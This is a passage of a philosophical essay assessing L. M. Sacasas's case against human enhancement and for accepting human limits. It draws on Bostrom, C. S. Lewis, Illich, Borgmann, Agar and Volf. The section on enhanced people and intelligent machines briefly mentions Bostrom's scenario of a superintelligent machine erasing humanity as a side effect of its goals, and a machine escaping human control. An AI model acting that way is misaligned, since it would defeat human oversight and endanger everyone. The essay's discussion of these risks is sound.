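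He also says the risks would fall unevenly on people who chose enhancement and on people "who did not or could not". The day before, he had been debating innovation with Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who defends the freedom to innovate. *Who Really Believes in “Permissionless Innovation”?* (Thierer, 2013) compares three policies: complete freedom to experiment, general freedom with possible later restrictions, and a precautionary rule requiring developers to prove first that an invention is harmless. Sacasas doesn't choose among them. He says societies have no good way to decide who should bear the risks of new technology, and that he has no solution either. He thinks people tolerate this because they assume technology eventually benefits everyone, and because they find it hard to imagine a common good that could justify limiting individual freedom.

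People who cannot afford enhancement need a different remedy from people who do not want it. A government could help the poor by paying for their implants, but that would only increase the pressure on someone who objects to having one, because more of her competitors would have them.

### Books, cars and the duty to enhance

The obvious reply is that people already live with this kind of pressure and are mostly glad of it. Bostrom (2008) points out in *Smart Policy* that many methods of improving the mind are mundane, and that people have practised some of them for thousands of years. An adult who cannot read is shut out of most jobs, and governments compel children to go to school. People also face pressure to own a car, since it is hard to hold a job without one in much of America. Sacasas agrees that the problem is not "unique to these sorts of technologies".

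Cars are a weak counterexample to Sacasas's argument. Ivan Illich used them as an example of a "radical monopoly", because once people have rebuilt a city for cars, nobody can get around it on foot, including those who never wanted to drive. Sacasas can say that enhancement would repeat this mistake inside the body. Literacy is a harder case for Sacasas. Illich attacked compulsory schooling, but he did not think people would be better off unable to read. Being able to read is valuable no matter how many other people can, and most countries teach it to every child. If an enhancement were valuable in the same way, the pressure to accept it would not be much of an objection.

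In *Enhancement*, Danaher argues that when some people have an unfair advantage, it is often better to give it to everyone than to take it away. He allows that sports may ban drugs, because their rules are arbitrary, but thinks that "real life is not like sport". That is true of much of life, and he is right that a surgeon who could operate better on a safe drug would not be cheating. But when a hundred applicants compete for twenty posts, the number of winners is fixed, as it is in sport, and giving everyone the implant leaves each applicant $10,000 poorer.

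The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane offer another way to answer Sacasas, by defining enhancement differently. In Danaher's summary, they count any change to a person's biology or psychology as an enhancement if it raises her well-being above what it was before. By that test, the memory implant in the example is not an enhancement once everybody has it, since each buyer is worse off than she was at the start. A defender of enhancement can therefore say that he never favoured such implants. But the definition does not stop people from buying them, because each applicant is better off with the implant than she would be as the only one without it.

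Savulescu and Kahane also make Sacasas's worry more serious. They argued in 2009 that parents have a moral reason to choose the child likely to have the best life from among those they could have. Levin lists this among the transhumanist arguments that make enhancement a moral requirement. She warns that moral demands easily turn into social and political ones when they are based on producing the most welfare, as they are for utilitarians. Savulescu and Kahane would leave the decision to the parents. Still, a couple who declined would face other people's disapproval as well as their child's disadvantage, so the pressure Sacasas calls "tacit" would hardly be tacit anymore.

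### Implants since 2014

Sacasas quoted the prediction about jobs and mates without its timetable. Marcus and Koch expected implants to go first to people with severe disabilities, then to people with milder ones, and only later to healthy people. They thought it might take more than two decades before a device could let a golfer skip practising, and their boldest claims were about the end of the century. They also expected parents and armies to be early customers, noting that some parents already let their children take the stimulant Adderall before a big exam.

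Brain implants are still at the medical stage. They restore abilities that illness or injury has taken away, and no company sells one that makes a healthy person cleverer. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, put its first device into a paralysed man's brain in January 2024. By September 2025 the company reported twelve users, all severely paralysed, who control computers by thinking about moving. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that an implant had let a man with motor neurone disease "speak" through a computer, with about 97 per cent of the words correct.

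Drugs have not produced superhumans. Danaher finds that in most studies the effects of enhancement technologies are modest and often ambiguous, and he considers this the most persuasive objection to the enhancement project. It also weakens Sacasas's argument about the pressure to enhance, because people don't fall behind by refusing technologies that barely work.

Danaher adds that cars and books are also enhancements, though they work from outside the body. If so, Sacasas's argument already applies to AI. A programmer who refuses to use AI at work is in much the same position as the applicant who refuses the implant, although a programmer who does use AI can switch it off in the evening.

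### Lewis and the Conditioners

Sacasas ends the 2014 post with C. S. Lewis, the Oxford critic and Christian writer. Lewis (1943) argued in *The Abolition of Man* that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. A passenger can fly only if an airline agrees to sell him a seat. The aeroplane and the wireless also make people targets for bombs and propaganda. People who use contraception to breed selectively decide what later generations will be like without asking them. Lewis thought that power over nature must always work this way, whoever holds it and whether or not they misuse it.

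The history of one implant supports his point about the passenger. Marcus and Koch mention that American regulators had just approved the first retinal implant, made by Second Sight. The company later stopped making it and nearly went out of business, and in 2022 the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that more than 350 people had been left with devices in their eyes that nobody would repair or upgrade. Danaher thinks the question of who owns and controls the means of enhancement may be the greatest ethical challenge of our time.

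Lewis's largest claim is that if one generation learns to make its descendants whatever it pleases, all later generations will be weaker, even if they inherit wonderful machines, because the earlier generation will have already decided how they use them. Within that generation, a few hundred planners, whom he calls Conditioners, would rule billions. Earlier teachers also shaped children, but they passed on a morality that also bound the teachers themselves. The Conditioners would decide what people felt was right and wrong, so they could not rely on conscience to make that decision and would be left with their own impulses.

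Sacasas keeps Lewis's Conditioners but leaves out the reasoning about conscience. He also calls them "Last Men", although Lewis used that term for the people at the end of history, who have the least power of all. Nietzsche's last men are comfortable people who say they have invented happiness, so the name would suit the people in Sacasas's picture of super well-being much better than those who engineer it.

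Lewis's argument is in tension with the rest of the post. In the job market nobody is in charge, and the harm comes from many people each making a sensible choice, whereas Lewis feared a small group backed by the power of the state. Sacasas moves from one to the other without explaining how they connect. He comes closer to an explanation in another post, *The Transhumanist Logic of Technological Innovation*. A society that believes it must always innovate, and that has no settled idea of what human beings are for, will sooner or later make people themselves "the final field for innovation", even if no Conditioner plans it.

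*The Invention of Man* (Jordan, 2008), a transhumanist reply to Lewis, deliberately avoids discussing the Conditioners. Jordan hopes that people who understand their own minds will see the urge to dominate as a leftover from evolution and lose interest in it. This hope is about how powerful people will behave, but Lewis's argument was about the power itself.

Bostrom gives a better answer in his essay on posthuman dignity, where he discusses Hans Jonas, who also feared that the living would hold power over defenceless descendants. Bostrom replies that the descendants would not be defenceless, because they would have better technology than we do and could make themselves less healthy or less intelligent if they preferred. He adds that the alternative to choosing a child's capacities is to leave them to blind chance, which has had terrible results. Lewis called the conditioned "artefacts",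 but Bostrom denies that a designed person is less of a person. First Things' *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”* quotes his view that dignity depends on what we are and can become, and not on "our causal origin".

This answer works well when parents give a child health or intelligence, since these help her do almost anything she may want to do, including reject her parents' plans. It is weaker when they shape what she wants. Jordan, writing about people who alter their own minds, concedes that technology might let them reverse a change, but adds that whether they wished to "would depend upon the changes made". A child whose parents had chosen to make her content could undo their choice but would have little reason to. Of the three transhumanist aims, super well-being is therefore the most exposed to Lewis's objection.

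### Enhanced people and intelligent machines

Sacasas extended Lewis's argument later in 2014, in *Are Human Enhancement and AI Incompatible?*. Lewis had warned that some people would master others. Sacasas adds that the tools might finally destroy everyone, however enhanced they had become. He had read only an extract from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in the online magazine Slate, where Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine need not share any human goals and could wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing its own. Sacasas imagines people at last learning to move their minds into computers, only for a machine to erase them during some trivial task, an outcome he calls "nihilistically comic".

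Sacasas guessed correctly from the chapter titles that Bostrom's remedy would be to give machines the right values. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* describes the proposal that the machine should pursue the values people would ask it to pursue if they were as intelligent as it is. To Sacasas this is the old project of rational control again. But the book also takes up Sacasas's title question. Bostrom considers whether cleverer humans would make AI more dangerous, because they would build it sooner, or safer, because they would be better at working out how to control it. He leans towards the view that they would make it safer.

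"Incompatible" is too strong in any case, because Sacasas shows only that one project might wreck the other. Bostrom had acknowledged that risk years before in *Transhumanist Values*, where he wrote that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism" and that people could misuse future technology to cause enormous harm.

More generally, Sacasas argues that engineers plan rationally, but nobody can foresee all the consequences of what they make. That is tolerable with hammers or bicycles, less so with power grids, and even less so with technologies that might change human nature or end it. He suspects that people go on regardless because they judge each new technology by its efficiency, a standard they have picked up from technology itself. But nobody can foresee all the consequences of holding back, either. Ignorance favours caution only when wrongly going ahead would be much worse,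 or much harder to undo, than wrongly holding back. That is plausible for a machine that could escape human control, but much less so for a drug that slows ageing.

Koch (2017) has since drawn the opposite conclusion from Sacasas, arguing in *To Keep Up With AI, We'll Need High-Tech Brains* that people will need to enhance their brains to avoid a dystopian future driven by AI. This argument combines Sacasas's two worries, because the competitor that people must keep up with is now a machine.

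By 2026 the machines are far ahead in that race. AI systems do a growing share of skilled work in mathematics and programming, methods for controlling them are still imperfect, and implants are still only for patients. It is doubtful that Koch's remedy could arrive in time, or that a faster link to a computer would help much if the computer did the thinking. Such capable AI would also change the job market Sacasas had in mind. If a machine can do the work better than any applicant, with or without an implant, the employer has no reason to fill the twenty posts, and nobody gains an advantage by having the operation.

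## The case for accepting human limits

In the spring of 2018, after a political consultancy had harvested the data of more than 87 million Facebook users, critics wanted better privacy rules and more honest companies. In his essay *The Tech Backlash We Really Need*, Sacasas (2018) thought this didn't go far enough, because nobody was asking the question behind his positive view, "if there are limits appropriate to the human condition". He named three that people find hard to accept: limits on what we can or ought to know, on the size of the communities that can sustain good relationships, and on our power over nature.

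The physician Matthew Loftus (2018) gave an example of the limit on power in *limits appropriate to the human condition*, pointing out that it is harder to keep a proportional sense of justice if you can blow up a village in another country by pushing a button. Someone who had to walk there with a sword would have time to reconsider.

Neither of these texts is about ageing or death, but Sacasas discusses the body more directly in his interviews. In *Natural Limits*, a podcast conversation from the pandemic, he said it was "fundamentally good" that he has one body, in one place, at one moment. He told Davis that human limits don't necessarily exist to be overcome, and that they help us flourish.

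Transhumanists can easily accept that people need some limits without accepting that people need the limits they have now. Someone who lived for five hundred years would still be in one place at a time, and would still have to choose whom to spend an evening with. To disagree with transhumanists, Sacasas has to defend particular limits that they want to remove.

### Illich, Berry and Arendt

Sacasas takes from Ivan Illich the idea that a tool can defeat its own purpose once people use it on too large a scale. Illich opens *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) with two turning points in medicine. Around 1913, a patient first had a better than even chance of getting an effective treatment from a trained doctor. By the mid-1950s, Illich thought, medicine had begun to cause a good deal of illness. Sacasas mentions the harm from frequent X-rays as an example. Beyond the second turning point, he says,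 people cannot solve the problem by learning to cope better, and institutions can only offer more of what is causing it. Illich compared this to the escalation of the Vietnam War.

Illich was wrong about medicine as a whole. American life expectancy was just under 70 in 1955 and is now about 79, partly because doctors now treat heart disease much better. Sacasas himself calls this "contested territory". Illich had a better case about people who spend their last months attached to a machine and away from their friends, and he acted on it by never having his own cancer treated. But transhumanists want to get rid of that long decline too. Illich's test also applies to tools, not to human nature. A drug that slowed ageing would pass until it did more harm than good.

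Wendell Berry contributes to this case mostly through "Faustian Economics", a 2008 essay in *Harper's*. Mars Hill Audio's *A devilish temptation* quotes Berry's complaint that modern society rests on "delusional assumptions of limitlessness", by which he means limitless growth, wants and wealth. Sacasas keeps returning to a more cheerful passage, in which Berry writes that limits, properly understood, are "inducements to formal elaboration and elegance", and that a small place can offer more work, learning and beauty than anyone could exhaust in a lifetime. Sacasas adds the examples of dancers, athletes and artists, who do beautiful things by working within the rules of a form.

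In an interview quoted by Mere Orthodoxy, Berry says that "Nothing can take form except within limits." That is true, but it doesn't establish where the limits should be. A fourteen-line sonnet has form, and so does a ten-thousand-line epic. Berry's farm is a good argument against wanting more land but a poor one against wanting more years, because a farmer who hasn't exhausted what his land offers in one lifetime has a reason to want another lifetime.

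In her remark about the rebellion against human existence, Hannah Arendt calls that existence "a free gift from nowhere (secularly speaking)", which the man of the future wants to exchange for something he has made himself. Sacasas posted the passage without arguing for it. Arendt says there that people may well be able to make the exchange, but she doesn't say it would be wrong. She considers whether to make it a political question, which people shouldn't leave to scientists or professional politicians.

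Sacasas goes further than Arendt when he tells Davis that we should, at least to some degree, receive the world with gratitude. Bostrom counters in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" that nature's gifts are "sometimes poisoned and should not always be accepted", and lists cancer, malaria, dementia and ageing among them. Sacasas would surely reject cancer and malaria, so he needs a way to tell which gifts to accept.

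### Troubles worth having

His best example is in *Home*, a Frailest Thing post about the journalist Rod Dreher's book on his sister, Ruthie Leming. Dreher left their small Louisiana town for a career in big cities, while Leming stayed and taught there. When she got lung cancer, the town looked after her and her family so generously that Dreher moved back after her death. Sacasas concludes that the real threat to community is people's refusal to limit their ambition and autonomy. He admits that he has used the internet to escape the limits of his own time and place.

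Sacasas borrows a distinction from the philosopher Albert Borgmann between troubles we put up with only because we have to, which we should get rid of when we can, and troubles we should accept even when we could escape them. Borgmann's example of the second kind was cooking a meal and getting everyone to the table. Leming's cancer was the first kind, and nobody would have withheld a cure to preserve the town's kindness. Looking after her and her children was the second kind, because her neighbours could have avoided the work but were better for doing it.

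Sacasas named one of his posts "Troubles We Must Not Refuse". On The Frailest Thing in 2011, he used Borgmann's distinction to reassure readers that accepting limits didn't mean giving up on material progress. He admitted it was "a hard sell".

In *Why A Life Made Easier By Technology May Not Necessarily Be Happier*, Sacasas explains what Borgmann thought people lose when they avoid trouble they would do better to accept. A wood stove heated a house unevenly and could burn it down, but it also gave the family a place to gather and everyone a job: the father cut the wood, the children kept the firebox full and the mother lit the fire. Central heating supplies only warmth. Borgmann is right that the stove did more than heat the room, although the woman who got up first in a freezing house may have been glad to be rid of it. People with central heating can also still light a fire if they like,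 whereas someone whose parents had altered her genes could not so easily undo the change.

Sacasas also thinks parenthood has a limit worth keeping. He borrows the psychologist Alison Gopnik's contrast between carpenters, who make what they have designed, and gardeners, who look after something that grows in its own way. A gardener can't turn watermelon seeds into tomatoes. Sacasas says that parents likewise receive their children as gifts and don't manufacture them. He was talking about upbringing, and the comparison doesn't by itself extend to genetics, since plant breeders have been changing seeds for thousands of years. The philosopher Michael Sandel made the argument about genetics in *The Case against Perfection* (2007). He thought that parents who choose their children's traits lose a willingness to love what they didn't choose, and that this is a loss even if the child is healthy.

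Although Sacasas argues for accepting human limits, he says that life is precious and that he understands why a patient or her family would want to try everything. But he regrets the loss of the "art of dying", the practice of living so as to be ready for death. Painters used to put skulls and hourglasses in their pictures as reminders of death. Illich recalled that in Mexico, a generation before he wrote, only the gravedigger and the priest had professional roles at a burial. Now death happens out of sight, and some people treat it as an engineering problem, which Sacasas thinks is a basic mistake.

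### Spectacles, vaccines and a life of 150 years

Spectacles and vaccines are easy cases for Borgmann's distinction. Being unable to read a road sign doesn't make anyone a better person. The Spectator asks sceptics of technology whether they regard the smallpox vaccine as a spiritual catastrophe, given that smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Sacasas can answer no, since he says in his discussion of Borgmann that people can't flourish where they are starving or dying of disease.

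A healthy life of 150 years is much harder to judge. Borgmann tells us to accept the troubles that make us better, but he doesn't tell us how to recognise them, and Sacasas concedes that this can be difficult. In *Natural Limits* he also says that who gets to pick the limits is "a thorny question", since societies have imposed them on women and others out of prejudice. He prefers to ask what kind of people a habit or tool will make us. But nobody knows whether another seventy years would make a person wiser or just more set in her ways.

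The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar draws a more definite line in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He accepts moderate enhancement, which raises an ability to a level within or close to what humans can now reach, but opposes radical enhancement, which takes it far beyond that. He argues that we value many experiences and achievements from a human point of view. Spectators admire a marathon runner partly because they know what it is to be out of breath, and they would find it harder to care about someone rebuilt to finish in twenty minutes. Agar also worries that a radically enhanced person might stop caring about the people and projects that mattered to her before.

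This gives a reason why someone might want human abilities to stay roughly where they are, as Bostrom and Ord's reversal test requires. Agar's standard allows spectacles and vaccines because they give people the sight or immunity that others already have. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, had the longest documented life. A life of 150 years would be almost a quarter longer, so it is a borderline case. Agar's reasons hardly count against it, since anyone can imagine playing with a great-great-grandchild at 130. They count more against a life of a thousand years. In an earlier book, *Humanity's End* (2010), he suggested that people who expected to live that long would have so much to lose that they might be afraid to get into a car.

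The line he draws also moves as lifespans grow. If everyone lived to 150, then 180 would be close to what human beings could reach, and each generation could take another moderate step, much as Tolstoy's Pahom acquired his land in successive purchases.

### The dragon again

Bostrom's "Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" challenges the whole tradition of the art of dying. In the fable, wise men tell the king's subjects that the dragon, which stands for death, gives life its meaning. The tradition's skulls and hourglasses may be like those speeches if people learned to praise death because they could do nothing about it.

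How people came to hold a belief doesn't show that it is false, so the fable doesn't refute Sacasas, just as his charge of heresy doesn't refute transhumanism. But the fable does show why he needs a reason for accepting limits that would still persuade people who had a choice. If people had always lived in good health to 150, it is hard to believe that many would ask to die at 80 to make their lives more meaningful.

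Sacasas could say that a person who will die at 150 still needs to remember that she will die. That would preserve the art of dying but remove his reason for objecting to the extra years. His remarks about death work better against people who hope never to die, or who spend their lives trying not to. He wonders whether they want to extend life indefinitely because they think it is the only one they will get. He adds that churchgoers are just as likely to feel this way, which suggests that most people like being alive.

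### Have people always been cyborgs?

Many defenders of enhancement say there is no fixed human nature to protect, because people have always changed themselves with tools. Sorgner put the claim in the title of his book *We Have Always Been Cyborgs*. In *Cyborg Discourse is Useless*, published on The Frailest Thing, Sacasas answers a version of this argument from Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel, two left-wing critics of Silicon Valley. They argued that human nature changes along with technology and so can't be a stable standard for judging it. They wanted the public to own and run technology, and thought trying to make technology more "human" was a mistake.

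Sacasas replies that even if we are cyborgs, we can't infer from this whether a given device is good for us. Tarnoff and Weigel cited research suggesting that the human hand evolved to handle stone tools. Sacasas points out that the researchers were less certain, and that the process would have taken many thousands of years. Human nature could change that slowly and still be a good guide to decisions about phones. He also notes that anyone who calls our species "essentially technological" is describing human nature. In his view, everyone who criticises technology relies on some idea of what people are for, and those who say they don't are hiding it.

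This is Sacasas's most successful reply to an opponent. It shows that a long history of using tools doesn't justify adopting a new one. But he doesn't say what human nature is, so he hasn't given a sufficient reason to refuse a new tool either. A reader commented that without an idea of the conditions in which people thrive, we could discuss the difference between eyeglasses and genetic enhancement only in economic terms. Sacasas agreed, but he didn't say what the difference was.

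A writer at Patheos defends the cyborg story because we can learn from how people and tools have changed together. That seems right, though the lessons would come from particular cases, such as how writing affected memory, rather than from the general claim that we are cyborgs. A writer responding to the 2018 essay, also at Patheos, argues that going beyond limits is part of being human, but that there are moral limits we shouldn't cross. Sacasas could accept that, which would leave him and the transhumanists arguing about which limits are moral ones.

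### The human of the gaps

Sacasas sees AI as another reason not to judge people by their abilities. In a passage that the writer David Walbert quoted in April 2026, Sacasas recalls the "God of the gaps", whom believers used to explain whatever science could not. Each discovery left less for them to explain this way. He thinks people make the same mistake about themselves when they define humanity by what machines can't do yet. He calls this the "human of the gaps", a phrase already in use by the time of Big Stone Heads' *Mind the Gap!* (2025).

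Mathematics used to be one of these gaps. On a 2026 panel about AI and human flourishing, published by Comment, the philosopher Meghan Sullivan said that before ChatGPT she would have let her students say that people are special because they can do mathematics and write poetry. She now thinks that answer is "empirically false" and points instead to our bodies, our capacity for love, our grasp of truth and beauty, and our free will.

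Sacasas, who was on the panel with her, was reluctant to give up language so quickly. He said he had never felt threatened by a parrot. A chatbot produces words too, he said, but "there is no self there", and it matters where words come from. He argued that texting his mother that he loves her is different from an app sending automatic messages.

He may be right about chatbots, but this is close to the mistake he warned against. A self is one more thing machines are supposed to lack, and he admits that he doesn't fully understand how they work. It would be safer to say that people would matter just as much even if a machine turned out to have a self.

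His practical advice on the panel was to eat, read and talk together. He also complained of "manufactured inevitability", meaning that companies put AI into every product and then tell people that its spread can't be stopped. The one use of AI he praised was an app that identifies birds by their songs. He hopes it will teach him to recognise them, so that he can teach his children and they won't need the app. Whether people can eventually do without a tool is a useful test for teaching tools, but not for all tools, since spectacles are useful even though wearing them doesn't improve eyesight.

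In *Do Not Resign From Life*, Sacasas (2026) argues that AI as companies now use it tends to demoralise people. It tempts them to hand over activities they used to find satisfying, and even students who don't use it start to wonder what their skills are for. He tells his readers not to give up something they are meant to do. If he is right, one motive for enhancement disappears, because a woman who loves playing the piano has no need to outplay a machine. But she might still want to play better, or to play for another forty years.

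### With and without a Creator

Sacasas thinks human limits are good mainly because God made human beings and called them good. He told Davis that the creation story, the incarnation and the resurrection of the body all confirm the value of embodied life. Someone who doesn't share these beliefs needs another reason to think human limits are good.

The critic Tyler Austin Harper used Illich to argue that we should judge AI by whether it strengthens people or takes over activities central to human life, such as dating. Harper considered basing this standard on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of the capabilities that every person needs for a decent life. A writer in Front Porch Republic calls that approach a dead end and observes that Illich's own arguments rested on theology. Nussbaum's list doesn't help us judge a life of 150 years, because it begins with the ability to live a human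 life "of normal length", and transhumanists dispute whether the normal length is the right one.

There are secular arguments for mortality. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would eventually become unbearably boring for anyone whose character stayed the same. Hans Jonas thought that the old have to die to make room for the young, who see the world for the first time. Williams's argument doesn't apply to a life of 150 years, but Jonas's does to some extent, because if people lived much longer, there would have to be fewer children or many more people. Jonas's reasoning would also count against ordinary medicine, though nobody proposes closing hospitals to make room for the young.

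A reader without religious belief can keep much of what Sacasas says, including what he says about shared meals and the small town and his warning against measuring people by machines, but she can't assume that human nature is good as it stands. If God set the length of a human life, he presumably had a good reason, but evolution favoured people who had surviving children, whether or not they enjoyed old age. The body's parts depend on each other in ways we don't fully understand, which is a reason to be careful when changing it but not a reason to leave it alone.

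Belief in creation doesn't settle the matter either. In Christianity Today's *The Transhumanist Question* (2025), the Yale theologian Miroslav Volf agrees with Sacasas that it is good to be "human and no more", just as it is good to be an eagle or a dolphin. Volf thinks God confirmed this by becoming human, with all our limits. But he also says upgrades are "not excluded", even tools built into the body. When a colleague held up a blood pressure pill and told their students that medicine worked better than God, Volf replied that he didn't believe in that god either, because he doesn't think God's work and human work compete.

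Volf asks whether a technology helps people to live like Christ, who gave up power to serve others. He doesn't say how many upgrades a person could have and still be merely human. His test differs from Agar's because it depends on what people do with an ability, not on how great the ability is. By this test, a nurse could accept another seventy years of life to look after her patients, but a man who wanted those years only for himself would fail even if he died at eighty without getting them.
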